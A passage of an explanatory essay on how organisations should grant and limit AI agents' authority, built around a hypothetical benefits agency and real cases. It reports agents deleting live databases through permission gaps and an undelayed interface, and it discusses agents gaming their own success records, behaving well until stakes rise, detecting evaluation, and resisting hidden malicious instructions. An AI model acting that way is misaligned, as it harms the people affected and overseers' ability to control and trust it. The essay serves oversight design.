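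A check of the kind Salfeld-Nebgen proposes would probably have stopped the deletion. The company could have required a signed confirmation, drawn from Railway's records, that no live service was using the storage. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An AI's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence, but a cloud provider can look up whether a live database is on a particular volume.

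But the check would not have helped if the agent could still find a token that bypassed it. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours to let customers change their minds. The agent used an older interface that had no delay, and Railway has since added one there. An organisation that relies on checking actions therefore needs evidence that every route to a dangerous action goes through the check. It could search its files for stray tokens and hire a team to try to make a payment that bypasses the hub. That is a lot of work, but much easier than showing that a model will never try to misuse a token.

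Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case like PocketOS's, in which an agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. Large organisations can make the same mistake. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, says any developer tool could have caused the problem, and stresses that it affected a single service in one region. For people who want to check each action, the remedy is the same whether the AI or the permissions were at fault. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to its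 live systems.

### Objections and replies

The main objection is that this approach moves the problem of evidence from the agent to the attesters. A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be wrong. Hardy (2026), in *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, describes a company that approves a transfer to a real supplier, for a real invoice and the right amount. Only the bank account is new, and the company changed it because of an email from the managing director's own address. If that happened with the $480,000 payment, three of the four confirmations would be true and the money would still go to a thief unless the treasury employee made the phone call. Each attester checks something different, so they don't back each other up. It would make sense to require two independent confirmations of whichever condition would do the most harm if it were wrong.

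Companies that already have such controls still make many mistakes. Trustmi, which sells software that catches payment errors, examined $240 billion of payments over a year and reported errors in about $1 of every $48 (Bacudo, *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, 2026). Duplicate invoices and payments made up around half the affected value, even though large companies commonly check for duplicates. Trustmi benefits from a high figure, so the true rate may be lower.

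The best reply is that attesters have much narrower jobs than agents. An auditor can compare 500 warehouse receipts with what is on the shelves and work out how often the warehouse is wrong. No test that simple can show how an agent will behave in every situation. This seems right, provided the agent can't alter the records the attesters use. If it can edit the supplier file, it could enter a false account number, and an honest attester would confirm it.

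Collecting several attestations may also be too expensive for routine, high-volume actions, as Salfeld-Nebgen accepts. For the benefits agent, automatic lookups in other agencies' databases might be affordable, but a five-minute phone call for each of 2 million claims would take about 100 full-time staff.

Checking actions also does little for decisions that depend on judgement, so it suits payments and deletions far better than contested claims. Before the benefits agent stopped a payment, attesters could confirm that the claimant had received two weeks' notice and that the tax office had a record of new income. This would prevent some of the worst mistakes. But a disability claim might depend on whether someone's back pain stops them from working, and no database records that. The agency could require a doctor to sign each refusal, but then a person would be deciding the hard claims again.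 Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the scheme enforces whatever rule the organisation has written and can't show that the rule is a good one.

Finally, many small actions can add up to serious harm even if each one is allowed. Suppose the manufacturer requires confirmations only above $10,000. An agent that paid a fake supplier $9,000 a week would cost the company $468,000 in a year, almost as much as the machine parts. Harm can also build up without any bad intent. If a large employer sent its payroll file late, the benefits agent might suspend 300 payments in a morning, even though the paperwork for each suspension was in order.

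An organisation can address this by adding running totals to the conditions. The hub could refuse a payment that would take a supplier above a monthly limit, or halt all suspensions once the day's total reached twice the usual number. Salfeld-Nebgen also recommends that people review unusual patterns. These measures can catch patterns that somebody has thought to look for, but an agent that spread the money across twenty fake suppliers might stay below every limit. To rule that out, the organisation would need evidence about the agent itself.

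## The view that authority should grow with the operating record

A new caseworker usually starts with simple claims that somebody else checks, and gets harder ones after some months of good decisions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that AI agents could progress the same way. An agent would begin with work that is limited, supervised or reversible. Its authority would then depend on its operating record, meaning what it has done in real or closely supervised service, including its failures.

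This view is attractive because nobody has to predict everything in advance. An operating record is direct evidence of how the agent performs in service, whereas a safety case relies on tests to predict it. Early mistakes also do little harm. If the benefits agent's first 5,000 live decisions are all small renewals that staff can reverse within a week, even a high error rate does limited damage, and the agency learns what the rate is.

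Shajari admits that the comparison with an employee is limited. A caseworker who could break the rules undetected may still choose not to, out of professional duty or fear of losing the job. Organisations rely heavily on that restraint and can't assume that an agent has it.

### From old files to working alone

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that work independently within set policies. They want each move to the next stage to be based on demonstrated reliability. For the benefits agent, it makes sense to use five stages.

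The agency would first replay past claims through the agent, as it would for a safety case. This should expose rules that the agent misreads and types of claim that it usually gets wrong. But an old file contains only the claimant's replies to the caseworker's letters, so if the agent would have asked a different question, the replay can't show what the claimant would have answered.

The next stage is a parallel trial, often called shadow mode, in which only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. It tests the agent on current records, including late and broken ones. When the agent and a caseworker disagree, somebody has to work out which of them was right. Shadow mode provides little evidence of how people will respond to the agent, because the agent never pays or refuses anyone. Fraudsters, for example, have no reason to probe an agent that controls no money.

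The agent's proposals then reach claimants once a caseworker approves them, and the agency counts the corrections. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, note that this count also falls when reviewers stop checking carefully. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

When the agent acts first and staff check afterwards, the agency starts to see the consequences of decisions that staff did not approve in advance, such as complaints and appeals. These reveal some errors more reliably than others. A claimant whose rent money stops will probably complain within days, while one who gets $50 too much may never mention it. The agency therefore also has to recheck a random sample of decisions.

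An agent that acts alone produces the largest record, but people have verified less of it. A month without reported failures might mean there were none or that nobody looked. The agency can tell the difference only if it keeps paying for checks on a random sample of the agent's work, which are easy to cut when all seems well.

### Rules for moving up and down

Most of these proposals make authority harder to gain than to lose. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent has a separate level of authority for each skill. It moves up a level if it needs fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, its latest correction rate is below a set limit, and a person signs off. If the organisation can score quality reliably, enough of the agent's work must also pass. Software demotes the agent without anyone's permission once its correction rate passes a second limit.

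Suppose caseworkers correct 9 of the agent's first 100 renewal decisions, then 6, 4 and 2 in the next three sets of 100. With a limit of 3, the agent qualifies for promotion. An agent that needed no corrections in any of the four periods would not qualify, because it had no room to improve. An agency should probably drop the first condition, which requires improvement, for an agent that is already good enough.

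*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) adds a minimum number of review periods before each promotion and automatic demotion after a confirmed incident. *Soei* (2026), which deals with coding agents, also calls for demoting an agent if a new version of its model does worse when testers rerun earlier work.

There is little evidence yet on whether agents promoted under such rules perform well later. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of drafts, using 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another AI model as the judge. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their stages with a customer service agent but didn't evaluate it in operation.

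### A Bayesian rule for setting authority

Ladders have a few levels and fixed limits. Matthew Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* replaces them with a calculation that the organisation repeats at every decision. Dixon intends the method for organisations in general and tested it on investment.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with probabilities for the conditions in which the AI may be working, such as calm markets or a crisis, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. They are not estimates of the error rate, and the AI's past reliability enters the calculation separately.

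The revision follows Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(i) = \frac{q_t(i)\,\Pi_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)\,\Pi_t(j)}$$

Here $\Pi_t(i)$ is the probability of condition $i$ before today's evidence, $q_t(i)$ is the probability the AI assigns to condition $i$ after reading today's information, and $b_t(i)$ is the revised belief.

To take an invented example, suppose the benefits agency needs to know whether the payroll data it gets from employers is sound or faulty. Yesterday it thought there was a 90% chance that the data was sound. Sound data stays sound overnight 95% of the time, and faulty data gets repaired 20% of the time. Before anyone looks at today's files, the probability that the data is sound is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. The agent reads the files, finds them odd, and gives only a 30% chance that they are sound. The revised belief is

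$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.875}{0.3 \times 0.875 + 0.7 \times 0.125} = 0.75$$

so the probability of a fault has risen from 10% to 25% since yesterday.

The policy then calculates a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

$$\mathrm{BaR} = H(1 + D)C$$

$H$ measures how uncertain the belief is, from 0 to 1, $D$ measures how far it has just moved, and $C$ is the expected harm. Suppose faulty data does 20 units of harm and sound data does 1. In the example, $H$ rises from 0.47 to 0.81 and $C$ from 2.9 to 5.75. If the belief had been steady until yesterday, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 1.4 to 5.1.

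The level of authority is a number, α, between 0 and 1. The organisation's action is α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of its established process. The policy picks α from a short list by estimating the long-run results of each value and subtracting several penalties. One penalty is for departing from the established process, and another is proportional to α times Belief-at-Risk. Under the paper's assumptions, a rise in Belief-at-Risk alone can lower the AI's authority but can't raise it.

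This approach suits investment better than benefits, because an investor can hold a mixture of two portfolios, but an agency can't mix granting a claim with refusing it. The agency could instead treat α as the share of claims that the agent decides without review, but Dixon didn't test that use.

Dixon used past market data and stored AI outputs to test how an AI's authority responds when its stated confidence and the quality of its evidence change separately. When he raised only the stated confidence, from 0.03 to 0.23, authority stayed at 0.761. When he held stated confidence at 0.626 and improved the evidence from a deliberately degraded version to the original, authority rose from 0.262 to 0.761. The first result was guaranteed by design, because changing stated confidence alone has no effect on the calculation. In the second test, Dixon degraded the evidence artificially and did not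 measure how accurate the AI's forecasts were.

The principle is still good because an agent shouldn't gain authority by sounding sure. But an overconfident agent can get around the principle through the probabilities it supplies as evidence. If the benefits agent had wrongly given a 95% chance that the payroll data was sound, the agency's belief would have risen above 99%, and Belief-at-Risk would have fallen below 0.1. The agent's past reliability would then be the main limit on its authority, so someone independent has to keep the record of that reliability.

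The policy reduced losses from AI failure but also limited growth when the AI was reliable, which seems right for a cautious rule. In simulations where a fragile AI failed, investments grew by an average of 5.6% a year under the policy and shrank by 2.5% when the AI had full control. With a highly reliable AI, growth was 6.1% under the policy and 8.9% without it. The policy scored higher than five simpler rules in three of four conditions, although the scoring reflected the goals the policy was designed to pursue. When the AI consistently performed poorly, a rule that quickly fell back on the established process did slightly better.

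### Authority that lapses with its evidence

An agent's authority can lose its justification even when the agent has made no mistakes. Shajari's main proposal addresses this by having the organisation set a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, software allows only as much as the current evidence supports under the organisation's risk policy. Even a genuine, recent test result may not count if conditions now differ from those in the test.

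Four kinds of change can reduce the agent's authority:

- Somebody replaces the model.
- The agent changes itself, for example by storing new memories or learning a new skill.
- Outside conditions move beyond those that the tests covered.
- Monitors find that the agent's behaviour has got worse.

Shajari built a prototype for share trading, with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the evidence supported orders of up to $10,000 without approval. When the market entered conditions in which nobody had tested the agent, its limit fell to $1,000, even though the agent had not changed. It also lost access to live trading and could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. In another test, the software rejected an order it had authorised before such a cut. Changing a dashboard's colours did not affect the agent's authority, since an agent that lost authority at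 every small change would be useless.

An agent regains authority when the old evidence applies again or new evidence replaces it, and the organisation's policy accepts that evidence. The agent can ask for more authority but can't decide whether it has earned it. In the trading test, the agent got its $10,000 limit back once the market returned to familiar conditions. Regaining authority could take longer after a change of model, because the new model may need its own evidence.

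The evidence doesn't settle how much authority is right. In Shajari's tests, a cautious policy allowed $1,000 and no live trading, while a bolder one given the same evidence allowed $5,000 and live trading.

*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) makes a similar proposal for software engineering at Ericsson's scale. An agent might prepare changes freely but need stronger evidence to merge them, and it would automatically lose permissions when that evidence became out of date.

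Shajari's tests covered loss and recovery of authority, but not gradual promotion. In the tests, the software also received direct notice that conditions had changed. In service, monitors would have to detect such changes, and the agent would keep its old authority until they did. An attacker could also fake signs of trouble so that an agency kept losing the use of its agent.

The hardest part for the benefits agency may be finding people to take over from the agent. Suppose several large factories close and claims triple in a week. That is well outside the tested conditions, so the agent's authority shrinks just when the caseworkers have the least time. An agency that adopts this approach has to pay for reserve staff or accept a backlog.

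### How far a clean record carries

A clean record on low-stakes work may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform when the stakes are high. The work is often different, as with housing renewals and disability claims, and few criminals will try to attack an agent that controls only $20 payments. Zhang and Zhang (2026) add in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that a record of competence doesn't show that an agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

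Shajari replies that authority should widen along one dimension at a time. An agent that had earned permission to place small orders in a few easily traded shares would still not be allowed to borrow, move funds or trade derivatives. The benefits agent might similarly go from renewals of $200 to renewals of $400, then to claims with one changed detail. This works when the next step resembles the last one, but less well when a step is unavoidably large, such as first letting the agent stop someone's only income, or when a failure is so rare that the agency would need an impractical number of cases without one to rule it out.

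A model update can invalidate the operating record, because the updated agent is in effect a different one. If earning full authority takes nine months and the vendor replaces the model every six, the agent never earns it. The best solution is to keep the old version in service while testing the new one on past cases and in shadow mode. This requires a contract that keeps the old version available. Some evidence should also remain valid after an update, such as tests showing that the payment software rejects large amounts whatever the agent requests.

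The agent may also influence its own record. If the agency counts closed service requests as successes, an agent that handles them can improve its score by closing them early. Zhang and Zhang would therefore want evidence from outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a fresh human approval. Britto warns that checkers built on related models can all repeat the same error, so adding more of them may not be enough.

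The most serious objection is that an agent could behave well until the stakes rise. An agent with hidden aims would have a strong reason to build a spotless record on small renewals, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could do the same in the early stages. Shajari acknowledges that good evidence may be misleading if an agent can tell evaluation from operation, but offers no tested remedy. Increasing authority in small steps helps less here, because the agent can wait until a step makes misbehaviour worthwhile.

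Zhang and Zhang's answer is a ceiling on the agent's authority that no performance can raise. A good record lets the agent use more of the authority below the ceiling, but only the person or organisation in charge can change the ceiling, by making a new grant. They prove that the agent's actions stay within this limit, provided that every route to a protected action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter and that the monitor correctly judges what each action will do. The agency would have to set the ceiling at a loss it could bear if the agent's good behaviour turned out to be faked, and raising it would take a different kind of evidence, however long the clean record. For the benefits agent, the loss might be one day's wrongly stopped payments, with money in reserve to put them right by the next morning.

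## The view that waiting has costs of its own

Safety cases, signed confirmations and months of supervised work delay the handover, and the existing office keeps deciding claims in the meantime. Some people therefore think an organisation should hand over authority once an agent will probably do better than the present arrangement, even if serious doubts remain.

The present arrangement can do serious harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Many of them were seriously ill, so a faster process wouldn't have saved most of them, but some would have had an income in their last months. About 48,000 people went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019.

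Officials have little reason to weigh the harm caused by waiting properly, because a minister will have to answer for launching a faulty agent but usually not for leaving an inherited backlog alone.

### The human baseline

People who hold this view compare an agent with the human baseline, meaning the error rate and cost of the people or process it would replace. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers get 4 claims in 1,000 wrong, or 8,000 a year, and there is a 90% chance that the agent would halve that. If it would, six more months of testing means 2,000 wrong decisions that the agency could have avoided.

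Suppose the other 10% is the chance of a hidden fault that makes the agent get 40 in 1,000 wrong, which adds 6,000 errors a month. If staff would notice within a month, launching now would avoid an expected 1,800 errors and add an expected 600. If they would take six months to notice, it would add an expected 3,600, and the agency should keep testing, provided the tests could find the fault. The case for launching early therefore depends on how fast the agency can detect a failure as well as on how good the agent is.

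Offices also have to measure the baseline, and few know their own error rate well. An office that counts only successful appeals misses the errors affecting people who gave up. The fairest method is to give the same sample of claims to the agent and to caseworkers, and have reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who made them.

The agency could also hire more caseworkers or simplify its forms instead of using an agent. Comparing the agent only with the present office is a weak test, because almost any agent looks good next to an office that has been understaffed for ten years.

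### When imperfect alignment is good enough

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, put this kind of comparison into mathematical form. They point out that people already delegate to others with different aims, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay. In their framework, whether to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, its alignment (how closely its aims match those of the person delegating) and its reach (the range of problems and actions open to it).

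Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to hand a decision to an AI agent, whatever the decision, requires near-perfect alignment. If an agency learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, it would have to adopt the agent's preferences in every possible choice.

Handing over a limited set of decisions requires much less. If the person and the agent would face the same problems, the person should delegate when

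$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}(D_A) \le \mathcal{L}^{\mu}(D_\pi)$$

Here $D_A$ is the agent's way of deciding, $D_\pi$ is the person's own way, and $\mu$ describes how likely each problem is. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average shortfall compared with perfect choices, measured by the person's values, not the agent's.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, because doing so is worth 2 on average. A third of the time she gets −5, so on average she does 1.67 worse than if she had known what was in the box. Bob knows more than Alice, because he can first look in another box and rule out one of the three amounts. But his own payoff is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, so he sometimes opens a box she would want left closed, or leaves one she would want opened. If he decides, her average loss is 1.75, so she should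 keep the decision. If Bob shared her values, her average loss would be 1.33 and she should let him decide.

Another example isolates the effect of reach. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice may face any of three boxes, while Bob may face those three or two better ones. The average result is 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob. Greater reach can also make results much worse if it gives the agent access to worse options.

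The benefits agency could face all three factors at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong approval costs $300 and a wrong refusal costs $2,000, mostly in hardship. In every 1,000 claims, caseworkers make three wrong approvals and one wrong refusal, which cost $2,900 in total. The agent makes three errors rather than four, but it is biased towards saving money, so two of the three are wrong refusals. Its errors cost $4,300 in total, so it does more harm than the caseworkers despite being more accurate.

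Its speed might make up for that. If getting a decision in one day instead of three weeks is worth $2 to each claimant, the caseworkers' total rises to $4,900, which is more than the agent's. But the agent could also stop a whole day's 8,000 payments by mistake, which no caseworker can do. A 10% chance of this each year adds $800 per 1,000 claims to the agent's total, making it higher than the caseworkers' again.

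The theory shows which facts would change the answer, but it doesn't supply them. It needs a probability for how misaligned the agent is, which nobody knows how to measure well. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the person and the agent both maximise expected value consistently, though they admit that AI models often don't. An extended version of the paper (2025) considers learning by trial and error whether to delegate, and notes that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

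### The UAE's two-year target

The United Arab Emirates is acting on this view nationally. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to autonomous agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The agents would do routine tasks and make decisions with minimal human intervention.

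The first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, appeared in May. In June the government announced 90-day sprints in which 50 federal bodies would develop their own agents (Middle East AI News, *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*).

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a platform called FedAI, where federal bodies can build and run agents on secure government infrastructure. Two days later the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud, the Emirati technology group e& and the language-model developer Arabic.AI, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

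Most of the programme's targets come from *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The assessment of how quickly federal bodies adopt AI comes from *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (News On AIR, 2026).

| Target or measure | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|
| Half of sectors, services and processes transformed within two years | Coverage and speed |
| Federal bodies assessed on how quickly they adopt AI | Speed |
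| 80,000 federal employees trained | Coverage |
| At least 50% less time to complete operations and develop strategies | Speed |
| Quality and accuracy of government outputs improved by 90% | Quality, which includes part of safety |
| At least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure | Security |

The accuracy target comes closest to measuring safety. An office that already gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate, so the target may mean removing nine errors in ten, which would be a demanding improvement on the human baseline. An agency could still meet it on average while the remaining errors all fell on the same few people. Secure infrastructure protects data and models from outsiders but doesn't prevent wrong decisions about claimants. None of the six measures limits how many people an agent may wrongly refuse, or how long a faulty agent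 may keep running. A manager whose office will be judged on speed of adoption has a stronger reason to launch than to wait.

The published safeguards are more substantial than one would expect from the targets. The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, described a federal "control tower" that records agents' actions and decisions so that staff and other AI systems can audit them continuously (Khalil, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*, in Arabic).

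In December 2026 the Cabinet went further and issued a decree-law, described in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026). The law lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions. AI systems may analyse cases and recommend an outcome, but they may not exercise discretionary powers. Each body must classify a system's risks before and during its use, and human oversight must be proportionate to those risks and to the system's autonomy. People affected by a decision with legal consequences must be told if AI played a substantive part in preparing it, and they keep their rights to object and seek a review.

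Under such a law, the benefits agent could probably renew a claim by applying a fixed rule, but it couldn't decide a disability claim that called for discretion. It is less clear how closely staff would have to check the renewals. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says AI-generated decisions need human review. Much of the planned transformation will be a handover if checking a sample of decisions is proportionate, but not if a person has to approve each one. The Cabinet still has to issue general regulations, which may settle this.

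The provisions Al Amir describes don't specify how accurate an agent must be before it goes live. The government also unveiled its tax-auditing agent seven months before the law. Some of the suppliers will help train the officials who use the agents. Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle are FedAI partners and among the nine training companies listed by Ata (2026) in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. They can probably teach staff to use an agent well, but they have less reason to teach staff when to reject one.

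### Rivals who will not wait

For a defence or intelligence agency, delay may also give an adversary time to get ahead. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum pressing US national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies, although the Pentagon and Anthropic already dispute who sets the limits in such partnerships.

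The memorandum also directs agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. This safeguard is important because an enemy could use a stolen model, and a sabotaged one could mislead its owner. But it doesn't prevent mistakes by an agent that nobody has tampered with, which can still misread a satellite image.

The argument from rivalry is strongest when the other side's speed directly causes harm, as when attackers use AI agents to break into a network faster than people can respond. It is much weaker for a benefits office, which is no worse off if another country pays its own claimants sooner. Acting on the argument can also intensify the rivalry, since a government that hurries gives its rival a reason to do the same.

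Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny take this reasoning furthest in their Redwood Research blog post on deferring to AIs. They think that if developers of very powerful AI are in a rush and can't get more time to make it safe, the best available strategy is probably to hand the management of AI risk almost entirely to AI systems, despite the "huge risks". They state this opinion without arguing for it in the post.

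Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. If these AIs were trustworthy enough, they would work on making their successors more trustworthy, so the first ones wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively put the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival projects. But their post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which they consider a large part of the difficulty.

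They would much rather gain more time, and a benefits agency nearly always can, for example by hiring temporary staff or running the old process for another six months. An organisation can rely on their argument only if it has run out of such options, and facing a launch date it chose itself doesn't count as running out.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Governments have automated benefit decisions on thin evidence before. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming.

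This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. Staff had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove that they didn't owe the money, and the government raised a debt if they couldn't prove it or didn't reply. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

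Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. The government conceded the point in court in 2019. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that it had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. According to figures in the commission's report, the scheme cost about A$970 million to run and saved about A$400 million. Besides refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 another A$475 million.

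Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that accused claimants of fraud. MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly, in this case over a quarter. It sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds.

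The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and about 34,000 of those (85%) were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

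The 44% error rate doesn't show how well those staff would have done without MiDAS, because they were working on cases it had flagged. An agency that wants a human baseline should measure its caseworkers' error rate before it introduces the agent.

MiDAS and Robodebt both followed fixed rules, which limits the comparison with AI agents. Anyone who read the averaging rule and thought about seasonal workers could have seen the fault. An AI agent's errors may follow no readable rule and may be scattered across cases with little in common. But a capable agent with access to payslips would probably notice that someone had worked for only half the year, or write and ask. If officials told it to average the income anyway, it might well do so and send the claimant a fluent letter explaining why the debt was correct.

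An AI agent that writes to thousands of claimants a day will also get no answer from many of them, and the agency has to decide in advance how to treat their silence. Passing those cases to caseworkers would prevent some of the worst harm, if enough caseworkers remain. Michigan cut hundreds of staff around the time it introduced MiDAS.

The slow response to faults in these systems is also relevant to AI agents. MiDAS made fraud findings by itself for almost two years, and Australia's Robodebt ran for more than four, despite the early legal warning and tribunal rulings against individual debts. Launching early is a reasonable risk if somebody will stop a faulty system within a month. There was evidence that Robodebt was faulty, but the people with the power to stop it didn't act on that evidence.

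Neither case refutes the view that waiting also does harm. Someone who held that view consistently would have rejected both systems, because neither would have matched competent caseworkers in a fair comparison. A trial on a few hundred old files, checked against payslips, would have cost almost nothing compared with the A$1.73 billion in debts that the Australian government had no right to claim.

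## The view that some decisions should stay with people

Some people would not let the benefits agent accuse a claimant of fraud even if it never made a mistake. They think it also matters who answers for such a decision, whether the law allows it, and whether the people carrying it out could refuse. Even a perfect test score wouldn't settle these questions. A reserved decision is one that an organisation leaves to people however good the evidence about the agent is.

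Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, treats whether a delegation is legitimate as a separate question from whether the system is reliable. A delegation is legitimate if someone with the right to authorise it did so, it has clear limits, people can follow and contest what the agent did, and they keep the skills to manage without it. Mateescu mostly has in mind users who hand over their own errands, such as booking travel. When a government uses an agent to decide benefit claims, the claimants never asked it to decide anything, so its authority over them has to come from the law.

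### Who answers for the decision

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might get nothing, because the agent isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, and some states are immune from such claims.

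This gap comes from particular immunity rules, and legislatures could close it by letting people sue the state. Some courts and tribunals already hold organisations responsible for their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and adds that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to a legal person.

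Compensation doesn't deter everyone, though. An AI agent can't be deterred by the prison or disgrace that a human warden may fear. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few participants disputed that liability will restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and may not share their aims. Caputo draws on the rules US law developed for this to discuss letting AIs help govern AI. The rules also suit a benefits office. For example, an AI agent there might propose stopping a claimant's housing payment after tax records show that the claimant has started earning.

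Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. For an AI agent, "stop payment when earnings exceed $2,000 in two consecutive months" would be clear guidance, but "reduce overpayments" would not. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports experiments that suggest another reason to avoid vague goals. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote exact rules for a machine to follow, and 12–16% when they only had to choose a goal for the machine somewhere between accuracy and profit. A minister could similarly set a savings target and avoid asking how the agent met it.

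Caputo also suggests that some matters may be too important to delegate fully, such as the thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI. For benefits, the equivalent might be the earnings limit, which people would set and the agent could apply.

Judges often can't tell whether an expert agency made the right decision, but they can check that it gave reasons, considered all the evidence and didn't invent a justification afterwards. US lawyers call this "hard look" review. For an AI agent, the log would have to show that it read the claimant's letter saying the job lasted only two weeks. The agent's real reasons are harder to establish, because a model can write a plausible explanation that played no part in its decision. An appeals officer could rerun the case without the earnings record. If the agent still decided to stop the payment, earnings can't have been the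 whole reason. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more than courts can now learn about agencies.

Agencies must also publish many proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Seasonal workers could have used such comments to tell officials in Australia or Michigan what was wrong with averaging their income.

People affected by an individual decision have rights too. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court decided that a man receiving disability benefits had no right to a full hearing before his payments stopped. It weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake, the likely benefit of extra safeguards and their cost to the government. Evidence of reliability is therefore relevant even here, since a lower risk of mistakes can justify a simpler procedure.

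Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the Supreme Court is still changing this area of law. Most of these lessons concern how to supervise a delegate. They are compatible with the agent stopping many payments under the right conditions, so they support reserving only a few decisions for people.

### Officials who refuse orders

The research organisation Forethought worries more about the people giving the orders. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that an AI that helped a leader stage a coup would be catastrophic however well aligned it was with that leader. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems replaced these people,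 a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

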